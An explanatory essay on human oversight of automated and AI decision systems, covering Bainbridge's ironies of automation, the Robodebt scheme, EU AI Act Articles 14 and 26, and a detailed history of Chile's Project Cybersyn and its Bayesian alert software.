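Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, people out of practice especially lose their fine sense of how large a correction to make (the gain) and when to make it. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore make the plant oscillate during an emergency, when it needs better control than usual.

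Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

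Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's opinion when their answers differ. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

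This view is too strong as a general rule, because a result can be easier to check than the decision behind it. A dispatcher can see that the plumber has gone to the wrong house without recalculating the route. Checking becomes impossible when the result appears too late, or when judging it takes the same skill as producing it. Refusing someone a benefit is often like this, because the refusal looks the same whether or not it is correct.

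Bainbridge also proposed that operators counter the loss of skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on simulators. Operators at one plant seem to have come up with manual practice themselves, because they switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. Practice costs money, however, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the most practice because they so rarely experience failures.

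*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's point to training and procedures, and argues that these work only because people vary what they do. It would count against Bainbridge if staff who had relied on an AI tool for years could, when it failed, handle the hard cases as well as colleagues who had never used one. Experiments have begun to measure how much skill people lose by relying on such tools.

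### How a human check can protect a bad tool

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed the discretion of the person using the algorithm, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

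Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In the research he reviewed, people tended to accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations of an algorithm often increased their trust in it even when it was wrong. He also argues that the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise have rejected. In his view, oversight can then leave the public worse off than an open argument about whether to use the algorithm at all.

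Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

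The argument about legitimacy assumes that officials would have examined the tool more strictly, or refused it, if they could not have pointed to a human check. Green supports this with individual cases, which cannot show how often it is true. Requiring oversight might also prompt an agency to test a tool it would otherwise have bought without question.

Green also cites some evidence against his first argument. In a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He says that how far such improvements can go is an open empirical question.

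Green wants to keep the overseers but require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. Refuting him would require evidence that agencies subject to an oversight rule made fewer harmful errors than similar agencies without one, and still rejected as many flawed tools.

### Blame for the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people usually ask who made the mistake. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they tend to blame whoever was closest. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

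Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as intended but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that started the accident. Newspapers nonetheless blamed the accident on "human error".

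Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Misplaced blame damages feedback because it leads a company to correct the wrong thing. If the company dismisses the operator but leaves the control room unchanged, the next operator will face the same misleading display. The operator's presence also makes it look as if a person was in control all along.

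Elish grants that the operators at Three Mile Island made real mistakes, and the official inquiry recommended better control room design for the people who use them. A critic could therefore reply that a thorough investigation can find causes beyond the person closest to the failure, even if early news coverage does not. Her argument implies that this will be uncommon. It would be seriously weakened if inquiries into AI failures regularly held designers, buyers and senior managers responsible, and changed what they did.

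### Institutions that no longer need people

Operators and caseworkers catch errors, but an institution that needs them also has to take some account of what they will put up with. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about whole societies on this dependence. It says people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. One is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotting or going on strike. The other comes from institutions' need for human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them, and some of them may refuse an order.

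If AI does the work, the second kind of influence disappears and the first becomes weaker. Workers who strike have no leverage over a firm that can run without them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on citizens' taxes. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position.

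People who hold this view think competition would drive the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight would lose to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Remedies in one area may cause trouble in another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

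The argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work, and that institutions behave well more because they depend on people than because of law or custom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. But rapid progress alone would not prove the conclusion. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens. Defenders of the argument can answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and that no country has yet tested what happens without that need.

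Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could help to test this argument, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. If the first two rose steeply for years while votes, strikes and complaints influenced outcomes as much as before, the argument would look wrong. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, but leave the question open.

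### Accountability sinks

An institution may stop listening to people even though it employs thousands of them. Davies describes one way this happens, the accountability sink, in which nobody affected by a decision can reach anyone able to change it. Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's ticket under a company rule. The clerk at the desk cannot make an exception, and the managers who wrote the rule never meet passengers. The passenger can complain to the clerk, but the complaint never reaches those managers.

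A sink forms when the person who delivers a decision cannot change it and the organisation provides no other way to reach someone who can. A rule book is enough to create one. AI makes this easier, because software can deliver the decision, answer the complaint and close the file without anyone in the organisation hearing about it. A sink may leave nobody to blame, unlike the case Elish describes, in which the operator is blamed for something he or she could not control.

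Davies concludes that organisations can be reformed, because if the fault is a missing channel for feedback, managers can add one. Those who expect AI to take over judgement must assume that managers won't, perhaps because an accountability sink protects the people who would have to remove it. They would be wrong about any organisation that relied heavily on automated decisions but still let people with a justified complaint quickly reach someone who could reverse the decision.

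### Robodebt

The case that best fits these fears is the scheme known as Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided a person's pay for the whole tax year evenly across 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and demanded repayment unless they could show otherwise.

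Consider a student who has no work from July to December and correctly reports no income while claiming a benefit for 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $1,000 a fortnight until the end of June. Her pay for the year is $13,000, so the average is $500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The false debt is then:

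$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = \$2{,}600$$

She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. The scheme could automatically add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to $2,860. The department often averaged over the employment period the employer had stated instead of the full year, but that period could be wrong too.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the public inquiry's findings on how Robodebt changed the way debts were decided. Previously, a mismatch with tax records was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer examined the file, contacted the recipient, and could demand records from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt removed this check in most cases and left recipients to find evidence that might be five years old. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each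 year of income. The first stage of the scheme covered 866,857 mismatches, which would have taken them about 43 years at that rate. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

Staff saw the problem. An early pilot implied that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60 per cent of the planned cases, but the department's 2016 briefings to its minister reported record numbers of reviews and omitted staff concerns. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes of hearing this, the minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response that did not address the warnings. The employee also said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already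 supplied. The department publicly dismissed the allegations as incorrect while introducing a manual check that partly confirmed them.

Outside scrutiny failed as well. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, but officials concealed important information from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report found the scheme consistent with the law. This gave it "a veneer of legitimacy", according to the inquiry, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The government kept raising debts based only on averages until late 2019. It eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

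This displaced judgement at the front line, because officers could not examine the evidence or correct the result. Recipients faced something close to an accountability sink, although a few eventually reached the courts, and the government settled a class action in November 2020.

Robodebt is weaker evidence that machines take over judgement. Its software did not learn and only applied a simple formula. There was also time to correct it, since critics had identified the fault by the end of 2016 and senior officials had almost three years to stop it. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Nataliya Ilyushina argues that the failure was in human judgement about what the machine could do.

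That reply is right about the cause, but it understates what automation added. Officers carrying out a bad instruction could have noticed that a particular student had no job in August. Without them, one mistaken decision about averaging reached hundreds of thousands of people. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* records the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. A similar scheme that kept its officers, let them cancel debts, and still produced as many false ones would count against this reading.

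Robodebt also counts against the simplest version of Elish's argument, because blame also reached people above the front line. In 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while the scheme was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people, and it referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

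The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, giving people a clear route to seek review of automated decisions, and publishing the algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that the government has still not set up the legal framework or the monitoring body that the commission also proposed. According to the piece, people who challenge newer automated assessments can get a human reviewer, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again.

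## The view that authority, not technology, decides the outcome

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records gave an officer a reason to investigate, but under the scheme the same mismatch could produce a debt without anyone examining it. Some writers on management technology argue more generally that the same tool can support judgement or displace it, depending on who sees its signal first, who sets the thresholds, who may act, and who is accountable for the result.

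Imagine a call centre whose software flags any employee whose calls average more than eight minutes. The company could run it under either of these sets of rules:

| | Rules agreed with staff | Rules set by head office |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the flag first | The employee, a week before anyone else | The regional manager |
| Who sets the limit | Staff and managers, every three months | Head office, once a year |
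| Who may act | The employee, who can get help or report a fault | The manager, who can cut the employee's bonus |
| Who answers for a lasting problem | The manager, to the staff | The employee, to the manager |

Suppose the software is the same under both sets of rules, and calls get longer because a billing error is confusing customers. Under the rules agreed with staff, the employee knows the cause and can report it. Under head office's rules, the quickest way to protect the bonus is to end calls early. The average then falls below eight minutes, the flag disappears, and head office never learns about the billing error.

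In his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says he thinks the Chilean system that Espejo helped to design would, if finished, have been an early dashboard. It would have tracked performance figures and raised an alert when one seemed to change. A dashboard is useful if it measures the right things and its users can act on them. A dashboard's politics, he writes, "depends entirely on who has access to the information", who makes which decisions, and whom they answer to. He adds that the figures must also be honest, since people may fudge them to conceal problems, exaggerate distress or set themselves easier goals. People can do this without entering false numbers, as the call-centre employee does by ending calls early.

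### Why information and authority have to go together

Espejo argues that these arrangements matter so much because, among people who agree on a purpose, those who can distinguish more situations and have more possible actions have more influence on the outcome.

An employee who recognises 20 kinds of caller but may only read the script or transfer the call has two possible responses. A manager who has 20 possible actions but learns only whether an average is above or below the limit can match at most two of those actions to what is happening. Staff therefore have little influence if their company shows them all their data but does not let them act on it, or if it lets them act but withholds the data.

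Espejo's condition about agreed purposes matters because an employee may know every way to shorten a call and still have no influence over whether short calls are worth having. When people disagree about that, whoever chooses the target has a kind of power that counting distinctions and actions does not measure.

The argument also implies that people can keep some authority by limiting what others see. According to Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), each Chilean factory sent the government only ten to twelve production figures a day. Officials could not see most of what happened inside the factory, which limited how far they could interfere. The number of figures was small partly because factory staff could not have tracked thousands. AI systems can track that many, so a company that wants its units to have this privacy now has to protect it deliberately.

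### How designers build authority into a machine

Eden Medina, a historian of technology, argues that political circumstances make some uses of a technology possible and rule out others, whatever the technology's merits. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Beer, while working for a government committed to worker participation, came to insist that workers should control the system and build the models of their own factories. He said nobody was better qualified to model a plant than a man who had spent his life working in it. Jacobin recounts that in the same period the American labour scholar Harry Braverman found that office computers were making work more routine and giving managers an easy way to measure each operator's output.

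Medina (2014) reports that Beer knew his tools could increase capitalist wealth or strengthen fascist control as well as serve socialism. Even a sympathetic government did not guarantee the result he wanted. Shalizi concludes that ordinary workers had almost no part in the system. The design gave the factory time to respond to alerts first, but staff sent them to the factory and the central office at the same time.

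Workers in at least one factory did use the figures. The government-appointed manager of Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, told Medina that mapping the main production indicators had motivated employees, who cited the numbers when they asked for bonuses and used them to promote collective production over individual results. When that manager left, Mademsa stopped all work on Cybersyn. This fits the view that authority decides the outcome well, since the workers' access to the figures depended on one person's support. But the account is one manager's recollection, and it does not show what a successor would have done with a working system.

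Medina's research complicates the claim that authority matters instead of technology. In Cybersyn's operations room, officials were to view the economy on wall screens. The designers put large geometric buttons in the chair armrests because they reasoned that workers had never used a keyboard and that officials left typing to female secretaries. Beer wanted no secretary between the decision-makers and the machine. The buttons made the room easier for factory workers to use, but they also left no place for the women who did the typing. Assumptions built into equipment in this way can persist after its designers are gone.

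Beer's plan for worker-built models carried a similar risk, as Jacobin points out. If workers put their knowledge into software, later managers can use the software without them. A company today could ask its most experienced caseworkers to correct an AI tool's drafts, train the tool on their corrections, and then decide that it needs fewer of them. The caseworkers would lose their influence over the work even though they had real influence over the tool.

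### What Article 14 requires

Employers use software to rank applicants, assign shifts and measure output, a practice known as algorithmic management. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers employment and sets rules for who must be able to oversee such software when the Act classes it as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an employer cannot avoid this classification by having a person approve each result, because a human check does not change what the system is for.

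The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with human oversight. Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops software to rank job applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses it is the deployer.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might reject everyone below a certain rank when the provider meant the ranking only as a reading order. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both.

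Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Notice that it ranks everyone with a career break near the bottom |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Realise that he or she has stopped opening low-ranked applications |
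| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is not an 80 per cent chance of success in the job |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the applicant whom it ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Halt a batch of rejections before the emails go out |

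Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police could therefore be exempt, even though a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as it did in Detroit.

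Point (b) names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that the provider enable overseers to *remain aware* of it. Article 14 itself sets no test of whether overseers catch the system's mistakes. A recruiter could complete a course on automation bias, describe it accurately, and keep approving every ranking.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though they may organise this as they like. If an employer has reason to think that a system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

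Article 26 requires the employer to inform workers, but not to consult them. It gives them no right to help choose the software, set its thresholds or refuse it, so any such right has to come from other EU or national law. In the call centre, head office could meet this duty by telling staff about the eight-minute limit before it took effect. The two articles give an overseer some power to act, but the provider and the employer still set the goals and thresholds.

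None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026), but an amending law came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those for employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law or in the safety components of such products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

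The high-risk rules also won't apply to a private employer's ranking software if it is on the market before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### What a power to override secures

A legal power to override is worth having because it means a provider may not sell an employer a high-risk system that nobody can stop or contradict. Also, if the recruiter could have rejected the ranking, the employer cannot use the excuse that the software made the decision and nobody could change it.

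But the power does not guarantee that anyone can use it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart does not show whether a recruiter has time to read the applications, or what happens to recruiters who often disagree with the software. Neither article expressly protects recruiters from a manager who marks them down for disagreeing.

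Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a person could have intervened only if they had authority at the moment of decision and enough time to use it. An ordinary log records what the system did, when, and whether it had permission. Suppose the ranking software sends rejections two seconds after it scores the applications. The log will be complete and accurate, and may name the recruiter responsible, but it will not record that the recruiter had only two seconds to intervene.

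The recruiter can still reverse a rejection the next day, unless the employer has filled the post by then. The time for useful oversight therefore depends on how quickly a decision becomes irreversible as well as on how quickly the software makes it. Janssen argues that a record can support a later finding that oversight was possible only if it includes the overseer's authority and the time available. He proposes to test this by giving three groups of experts the same cases, each group with a more detailed record than the last. If the group with a bare log judged whether oversight was possible as well as the group with the fullest record, his argument would be wrong or trivial. He had reported no results by July 2026.

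Even someone with time and authority can override only the cases that reach them, and Green's evidence suggests that they will often override the wrong ones. Article 14 also assumes that someone is at hand to oversee the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the article's approach ill-suited to agents that companies intend to run largely without people. The article will not apply to many agents at all, because the Act does not necessarily class them as high-risk.

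### Limits that no change of authority removes

The main objection to this view is that some constraints, such as out-of-date information, apply whoever is in charge. Cybersyn had access to only one mainframe computer, so its calculations were centralised even though its designers believed in autonomy. Shalizi judges that the figures took so long to travel to the computer and back that the software failed at its main task of catching problems early. Giving the factories more authority would not have made the computer faster. Automation bias raises the same problem, since a person with complete authority to reject a machine's advice may still accept it without thinking.

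The objection is convincing for Chile in 1972, but less so for an organisation with modern equipment. Shalizi says that Cybersyn's software would now run easily on anyone's phone, and that each factory manager could have a separate program for detecting anomalies. He finds it less clear why a factory would need to share its figures at all, unless someone at the centre could make good use of the combined data. A company that still sends every signal through head office has usually chosen that arrangement and some of the delay it causes.

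Managers also exercise authority through seemingly routine decisions about the conditions in which people use a machine's advice. They decide how many cases a person must check in an hour, whether that person records an opinion before seeing the advice, and whether disagreeing with it requires a written justification.

This view answers the objection about central computing better than the one about automation bias. A recruiter with plenty of time, full information and a supportive manager might still follow an AI's bad rankings. If most people did so in those conditions, redistributing authority would not protect judgement in that kind of work.

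Defenders of the view should also avoid tracing every technical limit to somebody's decision, because then no evidence could count against them. The call-centre company could test the view by running its two sets of rules with the same software at similar sites for six months, then counting how many mistaken flags staff got corrected and how many underlying faults, such as the billing error, somebody fixed. If the numbers were about the same under both sets of rules, authority would matter less than the view's defenders think. Medina, Shalizi and Espejo argue mainly from Chile and make no comparison of this kind, so their case about present-day AI rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

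## Why Chile's Project Cybersyn did not work as designed

Project Cybersyn was a system for managing Chile's state-owned industry with daily figures from the factories. Beer and a Chilean team built it between November 1971 and the military coup of September 1973. They wanted a computer to detect problems early and the factories to have the first chance to fix them. The project is therefore a test of whether a computer can strengthen feedback and leave decisions with people, though this one was slow and hardly anyone came to rely on it.

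Salvador Allende became president in November 1970. By the end of 1971, according to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), the state had nationalised more than 150 enterprises and put them under CORFO, a development agency that had never run the country's main industries. Fernando Flores, CORFO's 28-year-old general technical manager, knew Beer's books and wrote to him for advice in July 1971. Beer arrived in November and explained his plan to Allende, who, Medina reports, insisted on a system that was "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Cybersyn therefore had to meet political as well as technical requirements.

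### The four parts and how far each got

Beer would have liked a computer in every factory. Diego Gómez-Venegas (2023) explains in *Frictions* that this was impossible because Chile had only 57 computers in 1971 and a mainframe cost between one and two million dollars. The team instead used telex, a network of teleprinters that type out each other's messages, and called its part of the network Cybernet.

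The team probably found fewer unused teleprinters than the 400 or 500 that a popular story places in a storeroom of the national telecommunications company. Gómez-Venegas doubts the story because an inventory from April 1973 shows that the company owned only 265, with 50 of them in stock. The state post and telegraph company had another 182 in stock. A count from 1973 cannot settle what was in a storeroom in 1971. Medina (2014) writes in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* that Cybernet, the teleprinter network, was the only one of the four parts that Allende's government used regularly.

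Cyberstride was the software that checked the factories' figures. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a provisional version, and engineers at ECOM, Chile's state computing company, completed it under Isaquino Benadof. It produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. The project had to share ECOM's computers with other government work, and when the wait on an IBM 360/50 passed 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy Burroughs machine.

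CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator meant to let officials try out a policy before adopting it. Most of the work took place in England, under the engineer Ron Anderton. The team tested the model on national statistics and got poor results, which it blamed on the age of the statistics. CHECO never left the experimental stage. Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book on the project of any decision-maker consulting CHECO, and he thinks it would have been very hard to connect its models to the data arriving by telex.

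The operations room, a prototype where seven people could discuss the state of industry, never went into operation. The designers chose an odd number of chairs to prevent tied votes. Slide projectors put the pictures on the walls, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. According to Medina, a technician behind the wall was also to put up each alert by hand on a strip of acrylic tape, against green if the problem was still at the level of the enterprise, yellow if it had reached the sector and red if it had reached the branch. When Allende visited at the end of December 1972, the day was so hot that the electronics failed. "The projectors went crazy," one of the designers recalled, and a button pressed for one slide brought up another.

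### How a figure travelled from the factory to an exception report

Before a factory could send data, an engineer had to work out what was worth measuring. Tomás Kohn did this for the textile industry. He visited each plant and drew a flowchart of its production, with boxes for the stages and lines for the material moving between them. He recorded what went into and out of each stage, and left its internal workings to the people who ran it. He then looked for bottlenecks and compared the actual level of each important flow or stock with its capacity. Medina gives about five critical variables for each plant, fewer than the ten to twelve that Jacobin reports.

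Suppose one of these variables is a textile factory's stock of polyester. The store can hold 50 tonnes and has 40 today, so the index is 40/50 = 0.80. ECOM gave every index a code, and Gómez-Venegas gives a real example for polyester, TEXSAIMPEXISTENPOLSTW. The first three letters stand for the textile sector, the next five stand for the factory, and most of the rest abbreviates "existence polyester", meaning the amount in stock. Someone in the factory's operations department probably wrote the day's value on a paper form, and a secretary typed it into the teleprinter.

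*Stafford Beer y URUCIB*, by Víctor Ganón, an engineer who later led a similar project in Uruguay, describes the rest of the route. A teleprinter at ECOM printed the message, and staff there punched the figure into a card, which they fed to the mainframe. If Cyberstride found signs of instability, ECOM telexed the result to CORFO, where somebody analysed it and might then contact the factory.

Since the mainframe also had other work to do, ECOM processed the figures in batches, 24 to 48 hours after they arrived. According to Ganón, who was not a member of the Chilean team, the full cycle could take more than two weeks. Espejo, who was a member, remembers a delay of only a few days. Both could be right if Espejo has the usual case in mind. Waiting for the computer accounts for at most two days, so in the worst cases most of the delay must have come from people typing, punching, reading and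 deciding whom to contact, and a faster computer alone would not have removed it.

The difference matters to the factory. Suppose deliveries stop when it has 40 tonnes of polyester, which will last just over 13 days at 3 tonnes a day. If a report comes back after four days, the factory still has 28 tonnes, enough for nine more days, but if the report takes two weeks, the polyester will already have run out.

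In this example the factory would not need the report, because its own storekeeper supplied the figure, and only CORFO would learn anything from the warning. A factory would learn something new from Cyberstride only if the software found a pattern that staff had missed, such as a slow decline hidden in the ordinary ups and downs.

### How Cyberstride tested a new figure

To find such patterns, the team used a forecasting method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. The method allows for four explanations of any new figure. Nothing may have changed, apart from the usual small variation. The figure may be a passing blip, caused by something like a typing error or a late lorry. The level may have stepped up or down and stayed there. Or a new trend may have begun, with the figure set to keep rising or falling.

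The program gives each explanation a probability and updates it with Bayes's rule whenever a figure arrives:

$$P(E \mid y) = \frac{P(E)\,P(y \mid E)}{\sum_{E'} P(E')\,P(y \mid E')}$$

Here $E$ is an explanation and $y$ is the new figure. For each of the four explanations, the program multiplies how likely the explanation was beforehand by how likely the figure would be if that explanation were true. It then rescales the four results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

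Suppose the polyester index has stayed close to 0.80 for weeks, then falls to 0.70 on Monday. The starting probabilities and the chances of a 0.70 reading in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before Monday | Chance of a 0.70 | Product | Probability after Monday | Probability after a second 0.70 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 2% | under 1% |
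| Blip | 8% | 5% | 0.4% | 86% | 16% |
| Step | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 11% | 84% |
| New trend | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 1% | under 1% |

The products add up to 0.464 per cent. Dividing each product by that sum gives the probabilities after Monday. A blip is by far the most likely explanation, but only because blips are more common than steps. Monday's figure fits both equally well, so no calculation that day could tell them apart.

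Tuesday's figure can distinguish a step from a blip. If Monday's change was a step, the stock now stands at about 0.70, and another 0.70 has a chance of, say, 20 per cent. If it was a blip, the index should have returned to 0.80, and a second 0.70 has the same 0.464 per cent chance as the first. The step therefore becomes more probable than the blip. Had the index returned to 0.80 on Tuesday, the probability of a blip would have risen to 97 per cent and nobody would have needed to act.

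The full method also estimates the current level and slope under each explanation and uses them to forecast the next figure. Because each of today's four explanations can follow any of yesterday's four, the program has to consider sixteen combinations. It merges these into four before the next figure arrives, because otherwise their number would quadruple every day.

The method suits this job. A simple threshold at 0.75 would have raised an alarm on Monday and again after every typing error. If Cyberstride raises an alert only when the combined probability of a step and a new trend passes 50 per cent, it raises none on Monday, when the probability is 12 per cent, and raises one on Tuesday. But it needs the second figure, so a factory that forgets to send it delays its own warning. Someone also has to choose the starting probabilities and the level that triggers an alert.

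The alerts also didn't identify the cause of a problem. Davies, quoted by Shalizi, summarises the two possible messages as "situation nominal" and "there's something up at the mill". A person still had to find the cause, such as a late ship or a strike at a supplier, and then deal with it.

### Who heard about an alert first

In Beer's design, an algedonic signal went first to the factory, which had a set time to act before anyone above it found out. The Chilean team worked out a suitable recovery time for each plant. Beer called this "designing freedom". The delay was the factories' main protection in a system that sent all their figures to one computer in Santiago.

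Beer intended staff to alert the enterprise manager first, but in practice they seem not to have done so. Shalizi quotes Medina's finding that staff alerted the enterprise, CORFO's central telex room and Espejo, the project's director, "all at the same time". Benadof, whose office ran the program, told Medina that his staff processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's control room without notifying the factories' managers. Ganón's account is closer to Benadof's: CORFO analysed the result and perhaps contacted the factory afterwards. In a later account of the operations room, however, Medina describes the team as telling the enterprise manager first.

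These accounts cannot all describe the same routine. The practice may have changed over the eighteen months, or different people may remember different parts of it. Benadof's memory deserves some weight because his office sent the messages. If either he or Medina's book is right, the factory had no time to deal with a problem before others were told about it.

No technical obstacle prevented ECOM from following the plan. It could have sent the same message over the same line to the factory on Monday and to CORFO a week later. This supports the view that authority determines how a tool affects human judgement. The rule that protected the factory existed only as an instruction to the staff, who could ignore it without changing the program. Medina remarks that someone from the telex room might only have had to walk down the hall.

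The damage was smaller than it might seem, because a manager whose polyester had run low usually knew days before any alert and so had an unofficial head start on the problem. But managers had this extra time only because the system was slow. If the team had made it faster without changing the routing, CORFO would have learned of problems sooner and managers would have had less time to solve them by themselves.

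### The October 1972 strike

The network proved useful in a crisis it had not been designed for. In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against the government. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and some blocked the roads. Business associations joined them and locked out their own workers. Medina writes that the strikers had substantial funding from the United States government and seemed able to continue indefinitely.

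Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace, where the president and ministers would sit with party leaders and trade union representatives. He set up further centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex linked them to the palace, often through machines already in place for Cybersyn. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day.

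People around the country reported what was missing and which roads were open, and officials decided where to send the trucks they still had. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network made it possible to coordinate 200 loyal trucks. Members of the team and outsiders who used the network agree that it helped the government survive.

Cyberstride and the operations room had no part in this. Shalizi thinks telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record without anyone taking notes, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He also corrects the story that the network broke the strike. The strike ended on 2 November with a political compromise, in which Allende brought senior military officers into the cabinet and made temporary concessions to conservatives. In Shalizi's view, the telex helped the government hold out longer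 and negotiate from a stronger position.

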